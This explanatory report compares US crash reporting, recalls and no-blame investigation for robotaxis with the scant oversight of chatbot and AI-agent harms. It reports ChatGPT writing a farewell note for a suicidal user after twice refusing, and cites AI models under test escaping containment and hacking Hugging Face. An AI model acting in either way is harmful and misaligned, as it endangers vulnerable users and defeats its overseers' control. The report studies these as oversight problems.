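# Why accidents with self-driving cars and robots are investigated differently from harms by language models

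## Reports, recalls and investigations

In the United States, companies must report certain self-driving car crashes to a federal regulator, which can order a recall, and a separate federal board can investigate the cause. No comparable system exists for chatbots or for software agents that run on the same technology. Outsiders learn about the harm these systems cause mostly from the companies, lawsuits, families and journalists.

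At about 8:30 on the morning of 23 January 2026, a driverless taxi hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The taxi belonged to Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet. It had just dropped off a passenger and was travelling empty at 17 mph. The girl got out of a car in a queue and ran into the road between that car and the SUV ahead of it. The taxi braked, hit her near its front-right headlight and stopped almost at once. She walked to the kerb with minor injuries. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives this account. The NTSB is an independent federal body that investigates accidents and recommends changes but cannot impose them.

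Waymo told the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, about the collision the same day. On 28 January it filed the formal report that federal rules require, and NHTSA opened an investigation, according to the agency's opening notice, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). By 30 January the NTSB was also investigating, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles and Highway Patrol had met Waymo to review the crash, according to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Santa Monica police had also come to the scene, so five public bodies responded within a week to a collision in which the child did not need an ambulance.

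Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who had worked as a health policy analyst, died by suicide in Ithaca, New York, in early February 2025. Neither her parents nor her therapist had known how ill she was. Months later her best friend asked to see her laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, which Rottenberg had instructed to act as a therapist named Harry. In the log, described in MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), the chatbot urged her to seek professional support and gave her the number of the national crisis line. It twice refused to write a farewell note to her parents, then wrote one when she asked a third time. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, does not believe that ChatGPT caused the death, but thinks that without it her daughter would have confided more in other people and might be alive, Connecticut Public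 (2026) reported. The parents chose not to sue. OpenAI told NPR that it had continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses with advice from mental health experts.

No law required OpenAI to report this death, and no agency had a duty to establish what part the chatbot had played in it. California and New York have since passed reporting laws for AI developers, but these cover only a handful of companies and only catastrophic-scale harms, security breaches and losses of control (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*). A death like Rottenberg's would probably still fall outside them. An engineer would want to know why the model refused twice but complied on the third request, whether any of OpenAI's automated filters flagged the conversation, and whether the next version of the model would have behaved in the same way. Nobody with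 only public access to the chatbot can answer these questions.

Nobody had a duty to investigate the Santa Monica crash either. Under the U.S. Code, the NTSB selects which highway accidents it investigates. Waymo had to report the crash, and two federal agencies with the authority to investigate it then decided to do so. In Rottenberg's case, nobody had a duty to report, and no agency had a comparable task.

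### Four functions, several bodies

After a harm, an oversight system can collect a report, order or supervise a remedy, investigate the cause, and punish the responsible party or compensate the victim. People often call all of these "investigation", which hides how differently they work and how rarely one body does them all.

NHTSA's Standing General Order of 2021 requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. Specialists disagree about the purpose of a report on an AI failure. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, distinguish reports detailed enough for someone to work out the cause from reports that only flag an event for further inquiry. The Santa Monica report served the second purpose. NHTSA's notice says that the report prompted the investigation and lists what the agency still wanted to know: whether the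 taxi had shown appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, how Waymo intended its cars to behave in such places, whether they kept to the speed limit there, and what the taxi did after the impact.

NHTSA's investigation covers the estimated 3,067 vehicles that ran the same driving system, because they would all share any defect in it. If the agency finds a safety defect, the usual remedy is a recall, a legally regulated repair that for a self-driving car is often a software update. A recall can also lead NHTSA to close an inquiry. In May 2024 it began looking into 22 reports of Waymo taxis behaving unexpectedly or possibly breaking traffic law, 17 of them collisions. It closed the case fourteen months later without further action, citing two recalls by Waymo and its own analysis of the data, according to Reuters' *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior*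 (2025). NHTSA can also open a "recall query" to check on a recall, as it did in November 2026 for 2,895 Waymo vehicles after trouble around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

A remedy does not require a full account of the cause. A company can change how its cars behave in school zones, for example, without anyone publishing why they behaved differently before. The NTSB investigates causes. The Code of Federal Regulations (2021) describes its investigations as fact-finding proceedings "with no adverse parties" and says they are not conducted to determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame. Specialists call this a no-blame investigation. The board can admit the companies and agencies involved as "parties" that supply technical staff, and in Santa Monica it admitted Waymo and the city's police. A party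 may not send a lawyer, or anyone who also represents claimants or insurers. Other government agencies can contribute evidence but do not help determine the probable cause.

The NTSB lets Waymo help investigate its own crash because Waymo's staff understand the system best, and the board can expel a party that withholds information. It can also test a party's public claims. Waymo said in a blog post that its taxi had slowed to under 6 mph before impact, and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph, according to the company's own peer-reviewed model. If that is right, the crash is evidence for the technology as much as against it. The NTSB's preliminary report, which draws on video from the school's surveillance camera and the taxi's cameras, includes the 17 mph approach speed but not the 6 mph or 14 mph figures. The board had not yet determined the probable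 cause when it published the report on 3 March 2026.

Others assign blame and seek money. Police and prosecutors enforce traffic and criminal law, state attorneys general can sue companies on the public's behalf, and injured people and bereaved families can sue for damages. For chatbots, lawsuits also serve much of the purpose that reports, recalls and investigations serve for cars. Fortune (2025) reported on wrongful-death suits by the parents of Adam Raine, against OpenAI, and by the mother of Sewell Setzer III, against Google and Character.AI. *Another parent has filed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI* (Washenko, 2026) described a new suit in June 2026. A court, unlike a journalist, can compel a company to hand over documents. But it acts only when somebody sues, it examines only what the claim requires, and a settlement can end the case before the evidence becomes public. The Rottenbergs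 did not sue, so no court could require OpenAI to produce evidence in their case.

### Why a regulator may be a poor judge of accidents

Congress kept the investigation of accident causes close to the regulators for decades before separating the two. The NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* dates the work to 1926, when Congress charged the Department of Commerce with investigating aircraft accidents. The Civil Aeronautics Board took over in 1940. In 1967 Congress created the NTSB as an independent agency, but placed it inside the new Department of Transportation. In 1974 it moved the board out of the department, reasoning that no agency could do such work properly unless it was "totally separate and independent" from every other.

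The reasoning is that regulators have a conflict of interest when they investigate accidents. The Department of Transportation, which includes NHTSA, has wide responsibilities for how the transport system runs, and an accident may expose faults in that system. A regulator writes rules, grants permissions, and decides which complaints to pursue, and a bad decision may cause a crash. Even a scrupulous agency therefore has a stake in the findings, and the public has reason to doubt an agency that clears itself.

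The Santa Monica collision shows how such questions can arise. NHTSA had closed its fourteen-month Waymo inquiry only six months before. Nothing in the published record suggests that closing it was a mistake, but an investigator should be free to ask whether it was, and NHTSA would be reviewing its own decision. The collision also happened in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 40 feet beyond the end of a zone with a 15 mph limit. A defect inquiry looks for something wrong with the vehicle. If the layout of those zones proved to be a factor, whoever sets the limits would have to fix it, because a recall could not. The NTSB can address recommendations to cities as well as carmakers.

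The board's independence comes without the power to enforce its recommendations. It reported in August 2024 that it had issued more than 15,500 safety recommendations since 1967 and closed over 12,700 of them, and that recipients had carried out the recommended action in 82 per cent of the closed cases. That is a good record for a body that can only persuade, though it leaves out the recommendations still open. The board has investigated more than 153,000 aviation accidents but only thousands of surface transportation events of all kinds. The great majority of road crashes therefore never get a no-blame investigation, and the taxi in Santa Monica got one because the board chose to investigate it.

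### Embodied AI, language models and agents

The taxi is an example of embodied AI, AI that controls a physical machine such as a car, a surgical robot or a delivery robot. A language model is an AI system trained on text to produce text. A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, is a language model offered for conversation. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a browser or a command line, to carry out tasks in several steps. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, defines an AI system broadly enough to include them all. The definition in its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* covers systems whose outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments".

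Agents fall between self-driving cars and chatbots in how directly they cause harm. When a chatbot does harm, a person has usually read its output and then acted, or failed to act, before the injury. That makes the cause hard to settle, and it helps to explain how Reiley can fault ChatGPT's conduct without believing that it caused her daughter's death. Nobody stood between the taxi's software and the girl in the road. An agent can be like the taxi in this respect, because its output may be a command that deletes a file or moves money. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* summarises a 2026 event in which OpenAI models under internal test got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No user read a reply and decided what to do with it.

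In law, however, an agent is much closer to the chatbot. It has no vehicle for NHTSA to recall, and the NTSB's remit covers accidents in the transportation of people or property. The evidence also differs. A school camera outside Waymo's control filmed the Santa Monica collision. The main evidence about an agent is its transcript, the stored record of what it was told, what it wrote (including its reasoning, if kept) and which tools it used. Often only the company that built or deployed the agent has this record. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that when only the developer has such records, outsiders can't analyse the failure or hold the developer to account.

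Here, an incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, and a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Official definitions differ. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, requires reports only of "serious incidents", in which harm has already occurred. Industries with a long safety record routinely collect reports of near misses, because these expose hazards before anyone gets hurt. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for collecting reports of AI near misses.

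### Public incident databases

Without official records, researchers rely on public databases of AI incidents. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) pooled 9,705 entries from three of them: 7,027 from the OECD's monitor, 1,478 from AIAAIC, and 1,200 from the AI Incident Database. Each entry amounted to a single news article. The AI Incident Database's identifiers are modelled partly on the NTSB's database of aviation accidents. Its editors collect press reports and accept submissions from the public, but they have none of the NTSB's powers and cannot require a company to produce a transcript.

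Rottenberg's death is *Incident 1190* in the AI Incident Database. The entry is based on two newspaper pieces, one of them an essay by Reiley in the *New York Times*. It is dated 18 August 2025, the day the essay appeared, about six months after the death. If the friend had not asked for the laptop, or if the mother had not been a journalist, there would probably be no entry. In *AI Incidents*, the OECD expects media reports to capture only a small subset of incidents, since many never become public. The subset is also skewed. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that relying on the press overrepresents large, English-speaking companies, and Mengesha and colleagues add that sudden, dramatic events crowd out slow, diffuse ones.

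Counting the entries is therefore risky. A rising total may mean that AI systems have become more dangerous, that more people use them, or that newspapers have become more interested. Mengesha and colleagues tried to put a lower bound on the number of conversations in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. From the AI Incident Database they got two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025, the latter from just twelve entries. Six of the twelve concerned individual people; the rest were safety tests and composite stories, one of which drew on OpenAI's statement about its users. The researchers class vehicle crash filings as direct measurement, their top tier of evidence, and note that AI harms rarely have a single authoritative source of that kind.

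The OECD's monitor has wider coverage because it is automated. A news service that processes over 150,000 articles a day passes on the events that involve AI. Language models then sort these into incidents, hazards (events that could plausibly lead to harm) and irrelevant items, and summarize each incident from its top three articles. The OECD does not verify what the articles say. In the Hugging Face entry, the machine-written explanation classes the break-in as disruption of critical infrastructure. That label is debatable for a company that hosts AI models, and a human investigator would have to defend it. The monitor also gathers articles on an event for only four days, whereas the NTSB took 39 days to publish even its preliminary report on Santa Monica. The OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as a separate event.

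## The Uber crash in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 on the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, had fitted with its own sensors and software. Uber employed an operator to sit behind the wheel and take over if the software failed, but she was streaming a television show on her phone.

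The NTSB investigated the crash for 20 months. Its final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), covers the software's output in the last six seconds before the crash, Uber's staffing and safety policies, and Arizona's rules for testing. The board got detailed records from Uber but had much less success getting regulators to act on its findings.

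### How the board got its evidence

The board heard about the crash on 19 March and sent a team with specialists in vehicles, highways, company operations, human performance and onboard recorders. Under the law at the time, the board selected which highway accidents to investigate "in cooperation with a State". According to the notes in CustomsMobile, Congress replaced that phrase in 2024 and told the board and state agencies to coordinate so that both get timely access to information, including in criminal cases.

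In Tempe the board and the police worked closely together. Four days after the crash, an officer about Herzberg's height stood on the road at night in similar dark clothes, holding a bicycle, while another officer drove the Uber car slowly towards her. The driver could see her from 637 feet away. NTSB staff watched the test and found that the street was considerably brighter than it looked in Uber's dashboard video.

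A federal rule, reproduced by FindLaw, allows NTSB employees to examine or test any item in a highway investigation, including a vehicle. The board can also subpoena witnesses and documents, and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. Uber supplied its data when investigators asked, including a playback of the sensor recordings. Volvo's equipment had separately stored several seconds of data around the impact, so investigators could check Uber's figures for the car's movements. They could not independently check how the software had classified Herzberg, because only Uber's logs contained that information.

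The records also contradicted what the operator told investigators. She said that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash. The tablet's log showed no input from her in the 19 minutes before the crash, and records that police got from the streaming service showed that her account had played a programme continuously from 9:16 to 9:59.

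The board relies on its parties for expertise as well as data, partly because it has only about 400 employees for some 2,500 accidents a year, most of them in aviation, according to the NTSB's *The Party System*. In Tempe the parties were Uber's unit, two Volvo companies and the Arizona Department of Transportation. The NTSB's Ensar Becic chaired the group that examined the automation, and its other two members were the chief of staff of Uber's unit and a senior technical adviser from Volvo, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

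Party representatives sign an NTSB form certifying that they are there to help the safety investigation and not to prepare for litigation. The party rule, as published on FindLaw, allows the board to show one party's confidential information to the others, though the board must protect that information as far as it can.

A weakness of this arrangement is that Uber helped to establish the facts about its own crash and supplied most of them. Volvo's presence offset this somewhat, since Volvo had an interest in showing that its own safety equipment would have worked. The parties may submit proposed findings under a separate section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), but the board's members decide the cause. In this case, they faulted two of the four parties, Uber's unit and the Arizona department.

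The board published its evidence in stages. Its preliminary report in May 2018 gave basic facts, including that Volvo's automatic emergency braking was off whenever Uber's computer was driving, but did not state a cause. In early November 2019 the board opened its docket, the public file of factual reports and supporting documents. KPBS (2019) and Fortune (2019) reported on the software's failures and the unit's lack of a safety division about two weeks before the board met. Anyone could read the evidence before the three members voted on 19 November on the cause and the recommendations.

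### The last six seconds

Uber's software combined data from cameras, radar and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. It classified each object it detected as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its past positions and how objects of that class usually move. It generally predicted that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and that an "other" object would stay where it was.

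Whenever the software changed an object's classification, it discarded the object's past positions. The NTSB's timeline below, based on Uber's data, shows how often that happened as Herzberg crossed the road.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
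| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between the left lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
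| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; braking suppressed for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator turns the steering wheel |

The sensors detected Herzberg in time, but the software failed to predict her path. Her earlier positions would have shown that she was moving across the road, but the software discarded them each time it reclassified her, and started again with an object that seemed to be standing still or travelling along the next lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, Uber had not designed it to account for the possibility that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might be trying to cross. It could have predicted such a crossing only by consistently classifying her as a pedestrian and tracking her movement.

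At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software registered an emergency, which Uber defined as needing either braking harder than 0.71 times the acceleration due to gravity or a very abrupt change in braking. Uber had programmed the software to hold off braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path, or while the operator took over. Uber added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The car gave the operator no warning during that second.

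The software would then brake at up to 0.71 g if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually. It would not brake hard merely to make the impact less severe, although police calculated that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road. When the second ended, the software could no longer prevent the crash within its limits, so it sounded the alarm 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

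The Volvo came with a separate factory-installed system that could warn the driver and brake for pedestrians. Uber had set it to switch off in self-driving mode because its radar used the same frequencies as Uber's and the brakes could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with 20 variations in Herzberg's movement. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had a stake in the result, and its simulations assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the scenario on a closed course with a real car and a dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

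### The probable cause

The NTSB's reports end with a formal statement of "probable cause", which can also list contributing factors. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the Tempe crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system, because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. She looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and 23 times in the last three minutes. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding in time to prevent the crash.

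The contributing factors included Uber's poor assessment of risk, its weak supervision of operators and its failure to deal with "automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that rarely fails. Because of this tendency, people may supervise a system less carefully the more reliable it is. The operator had completed this route 73 times in self-driving mode.

Uber had made the problem worse. In autumn 2017 it cut the operators in each car from two to one, which let it put more cars on the road. The remaining operator had to watch the traffic and also log events on a tablet. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the footage. In reviews between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy and dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed videos of the operator in the crash,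 and she had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

The board traced these failures to Uber's "inadequate safety culture". The self-driving unit employed over 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risks of road testing. It trained operators on a closed course with motorised dummies as jaywalkers, yet the software it tested on city streets made no allowance for jaywalking.

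The board also listed two factors outside Uber. First, Herzberg had crossed the road away from a crosswalk, and the level of methamphetamine in her blood strongly indicated that she was impaired. Second, the Arizona Department of Transportation had not overseen testing adequately. The state didn't require an application or safety plan from companies that tested with a person in the car, so Uber had never submitted either.

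Whether the operator's distraction should come first in this list is debatable. The board wrote that humans are "very poor" at monitoring automation for failures. If so, a lapse like hers was foreseeable, and the decision to rely on one person with little supervision is at least as good a candidate for the main cause. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, came close to this view in a concurring statement that called the crash "predictable and avoidable". The order mattered little for the remedies, though, since all six recommendations went to organisations that could change how companies test such cars.

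Only the operator faced criminal charges. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted the operator for negligent homicide in 2020, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The case concerned whether one person's conduct was criminal, so the court had no reason to decide whether Uber should have kept a second operator, whether the software should have discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, or whether Arizona should have asked for a safety plan. Convicting the operator could not have fixed any of these problems. The case ended more than five years after the crash, over three times as long as the NTSB's investigation took.

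### Keeping the report out of damages suits

The U.S. Code also provides that "no part of a report of the Board" may be used as evidence in a civil suit for damages over a matter in the report. A federal appeals court, quoted in a newsletter from Alan Armstrong Law, read the statute's plain terms as making the reports inadmissible in civil litigation.

Companies have a reason to be candid because a plaintiff suing for damages can't use the board's conclusions as evidence. The underlying facts are not secret, and according to the party form, factual information from an investigation may eventually be used in litigation. A plaintiff in a case like Herzberg's could try to use the software's logs to show that Uber was negligent, but could not cite the board's finding that Uber's safety culture had contributed to the crash. The plaintiff would have to prove that with other witnesses, which is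 expensive. The bar applies only to suits for damages, so regulators, lawmakers and rival companies can use the report as they like.

### What became of the recommendations

The NTSB made two recommendations to NHTSA, two to Arizona, one to Uber, and one to the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, which represents state officials.

NHTSA encouraged companies to publish "safety self-assessments" of their automated vehicles, but did not require or evaluate them. By the time of the report, 16 companies had submitted one, while California alone had given testing permits to 62. Becic told the board's meeting that some of the assessments "read like marketing brochures", as The Truth About Cars' *Regulators, Mount Up* (2019) reported. The board asked NHTSA to require the assessments from anyone testing on public roads, and to judge whether each company had adequate safeguards.

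The NTSB (2019) sent these recommendations on 11 December and asked for a reply within 90 days. NHTSA (2020) declined them on 6 March, writing that it knew of no consensus among developers on how to evaluate such information, and that a voluntary approach was the "best and quickest way" to promote transparency and safety. It asked the board to grade this as an acceptable response. The NTSB's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems and Automated Driving Systems* still listed both recommendations as "Open – Unacceptable Response" in April 2026.

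NHTSA had a point, because a compulsory report that nobody knows how to assess could become a formality. But Pennsylvania was already reviewing companies' plans without an agreed measure of how well the software performed. The state asked, for example, about operator training, fatigue and earlier tests on closed courses. All six applicants had to supply more information before they got a permit. A reviewer who asked Uber these questions in 2017 might well have noticed that the company had little in place to stop a lone operator from watching television.

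The board asked Arizona to require an application with a plan for managing risk, and to have experts review it before granting a permit. More than six years later, the board still listed both recommendations as awaiting a response. Arizona had suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, but when the board published its report, other companies could still test there as Uber had done.

The board has closed the remaining two recommendations. It had asked the administrators' association to tell the states about the crash and encourage them to review applications, and closed that recommendation in December 2020. It had also asked Uber to finish setting up a safety management system, a company-wide procedure for finding and controlling risks, and closed that recommendation in April 2024, after Uber had sold the unit. The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* gives these dates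 but does not state whether the board was satisfied. Some recommendations are closed as unacceptable, and the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) has an appendix for them.

Most of the practical changes came before the board's vote, though critics can fairly call the process slow. Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018, 11 months before the final report. By then it had put two operators back in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and ended the one-second delay. It had also changed the software to keep an object's past positions and to allow for jaywalkers. Investigators had told Uber about safety problems as they found them, though an outside review that Uber commissioned also prompted many of the changes. Pennsylvania officials told the board that the crash and Uber's testing methods had significantly influenced the guidance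 they published in July 2018.

The board can also issue urgent recommendations before it finishes an investigation. After a midair collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, it issued urgent recommendations in March, and the board says the transportation secretary acted on them immediately.

The NTSB's lack of power to compel change is a harder objection to answer. The board has recorded no acceptable action on any of the four recommendations to NHTSA and Arizona, the only recipients that could have imposed rules on the whole industry. With that power, the board would have a regulator's conflict of interest. It can still publish its reasons and keep asking. In its *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021), the board again pressed NHTSA on risk management for road tests. NHTSA's Standing General Order of the same year applied only after a crash, but the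 board had wanted a review of companies' safety plans before testing began.

The board has also been asking, without success, for a federal standard for the data that automated vehicles must record since its 2017 report on a fatal crash in Williston, Florida. In 2026 it recommended that new cars with partial automation, which steer and brake but need constant supervision, record when the system was available and what alerts it gave the driver. It also asked NHTSA to require these cars to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes. Ford had no such notification system at the time of two crashes that the NTSB investigated, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, so its crash reports to NHTSA could not be relied on to be complete. Investigators in Tempe had detailed logs because Uber was collecting data to develop its software, though no federal rule required it to keep them.

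## The Cruise crash in San Francisco, 2023

The United States has had a national system for reporting self-driving car crashes since 2021, three years after the crash in Tempe. It relies on companies to describe their own crashes to NHTSA. In October 2023 Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors (GM) controlled, reported a crash in San Francisco but left out that its car had dragged an injured woman along the road.

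### The Standing General Order

NHTSA created the system under existing law. The federal vehicle safety statute already allowed it to demand reports from "any person" by general or special order, and its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) uses that power. The order binds only the companies that NHTSA names and serves with it, not car owners. In May 2026 there were 106 such companies, including carmakers, software developers and fleet operators.

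The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, partial automation that a driver must supervise. A crash counts if the system was on at any time between 30 seconds before the impact and the end of the crash. An attempt to switch the system on during that time counts too, even if the car rejected it. Without this window, a company could leave out a crash in which the software gave control back to the driver a moment before the impact. The company must also report a collision between others if the car's braking or steering allegedly contributed to it.

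The deadline runs from the day the company has "notice" of the crash. A news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit counts as notice, even if the company has not checked the facts. NHTSA's third amendment, which took effect on 16 June 2025, relaxed several of the requirements, but the previous version applied at the time of the Cruise crash.

| | Before 16 June 2025 | Since 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
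| Death or transport to hospital | Report within one day, update after ten days | Report within five days |
| Pedestrian, cyclist or other "vulnerable road user" | Same as above, if the crash involved one | Within five days, if a vehicle struck one |
| Air bag deployment | Within five days | Within five days |
| Vehicle towed away | Within five days | Within five days, for automated driving only |
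| Other crashes, automated driving only | All of them, by the 15th of the next month | By the 15th of the next month, if damage will probably exceed $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle struck something |
| Later updates to serious cases | Required at set intervals | Required the month after the company learns something materially new about certain items |
| Month without a crash | Report confirming that there was nothing to report | No report |

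The $1,000 threshold mainly excludes minor collisions in which someone else bumps into a robotaxi. The law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), which compares the two versions of the order, describes the changes as "slightly deregulatory" and notes that some people had expected the new administration to repeal it.

NHTSA's *Supporting Statements Part A* (2026) explains why the agency dropped the one-day deadline. The deadline forced companies to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while NHTSA often took several days to follow up. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a noteworthy crash, as Waymo did on the day of the Santa Monica collision. Some companies had argued that the deadline made inaccurate reports more likely.

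A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The order in its present form runs until April 2028, but NHTSA also needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, to collect the information. OMB last gave a three-year approval on 6 March 2023. NHTSA asked for another three years in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), published that May. It called this a "reinstatement" of a previous approval, whereas in March it had asked to extend a current one. The difference could matter because, under the Paperwork Reduction Act, nobody has to answer a federal request for information that lacks a valid OMB control number.

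NHTSA also wants to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would be harder for a later administration to withdraw. The agency had planned to publish a proposal in November 2025, according to Honigman's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements*. The proposal was still on the government's list of pending rules in July 2026, according to Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026).

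### What Cruise left out

At about 9:30 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing at Fifth and Market Streets in San Francisco when a car with a human driver hit her and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi in the next lane. The human driver fled. The robotaxi braked but hit her, ran over her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

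Exponent, an engineering firm that examined the crash for Cruise, found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Cruise had designed the car to leave the traffic lane after some collisions. That makes sense after a scrape, because a stopped robotaxi blocks the road, and San Francisco's fire department had been complaining that driverless cars got in its crews' way. But moving was the wrong response with a person under the car, and a human driver who had just hit someone would have known to stay put.

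Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and GM hired to investigate Cruise's conduct, later found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. That day Cruise staff met officials from the mayor's office, NHTSA and the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). The staff planned to play the full video and let the officials see what had happened, and they did not mention the dragging aloud. Quinn Emanuel concluded that poor internet connections had probably kept some officials from seeing the video clearly or in full. Cruise's statements to the press also left out the dragging and stressed that a human driver had hit the woman first.

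The written reports are harder to excuse, since no internet connection could have affected them. Cruise sent NHTSA its one-day report on 3 October and its ten-day update later that month, and omitted the dragging from both. A different deadline would have made little difference, because Cruise already had the video when it wrote the first report. The current form has a field for how the vehicle was moving before the crash, but companies describe what happened afterwards in a free-text narrative.

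The DMV discovered the omission because several agencies were investigating the same crash. The DMV wrote in its suspension order that the video it saw on 3 October ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the later movement from another government agency. It then asked Cruise for the rest of the footage and received it on 13 October. Cruise disputed the DMV's account and said it had shown the whole video, a disagreement that a written report mentioning the dragging would have settled.

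### The penalties

On 24 October 2023, 22 days after the crash, the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test without a driver. It found that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. It did not wait for anyone to establish the full cause of the crash. On 26 October Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country.

In early November Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to change the collision detection software so that they would stay still after a crash like this one. Cruise told NHTSA that without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A company could test for a long time without seeing one, but a fleet of thousands of robotaxis would eventually have several.

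Cruise's chief executive resigned on 19 November. In a report that Cruise published in January 2024, Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. The firm found no evidence that Cruise's leaders or employees had intended to deceive regulators. It had access to the company's messages and staff, and it was frank about many of the failures. But Cruise and GM were paying the firm, and the public had no report from a no-blame investigation, like the NTSB's in Tempe, to compare with its conclusions.

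In June 2024 the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi passenger services, approved a settlement under which Cruise would pay a $112,500 penalty. On 30 September NHTSA announced a consent order, a binding settlement under which Cruise paid $1.5 million for its incomplete crash reports. The order, which was to last at least two years, also required Cruise to improve its compliance with the Standing General Order and regularly report to NHTSA on its fleet, including how many miles the cars had driven.

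On 14 November 2024 federal prosecutors in San Francisco announced a criminal settlement in which Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Under the three-year deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors would drop the charge if Cruise cooperated with the government, reported on its compliance and met the other terms. The admission is hard to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's finding of no deliberate deception. A law firm that looks for intent in individuals may not find it, even when the company accepts criminal responsibility for the document they produced together.

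The three payments total about $2.1 million. At the current rate, NHTSA's share equals the maximum penalty for a single violation lasting about 54 days, a small sum for a company in which GM had invested billions of dollars. Losing the permits and the public's trust hurt Cruise far more. In December 2024 GM said it would stop funding the robotaxi business. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) identify this crash and Uber's in Tempe as the two that were enough to shut down a self-driving programme.

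The Cruise case suggests that a duty to report works best when the regulator can check the report against other evidence and another authority can take away permission to operate. NHTSA had Cruise's report and could penalize the company, while California controlled its permits and could withdraw them immediately.

### Tesla's late reports

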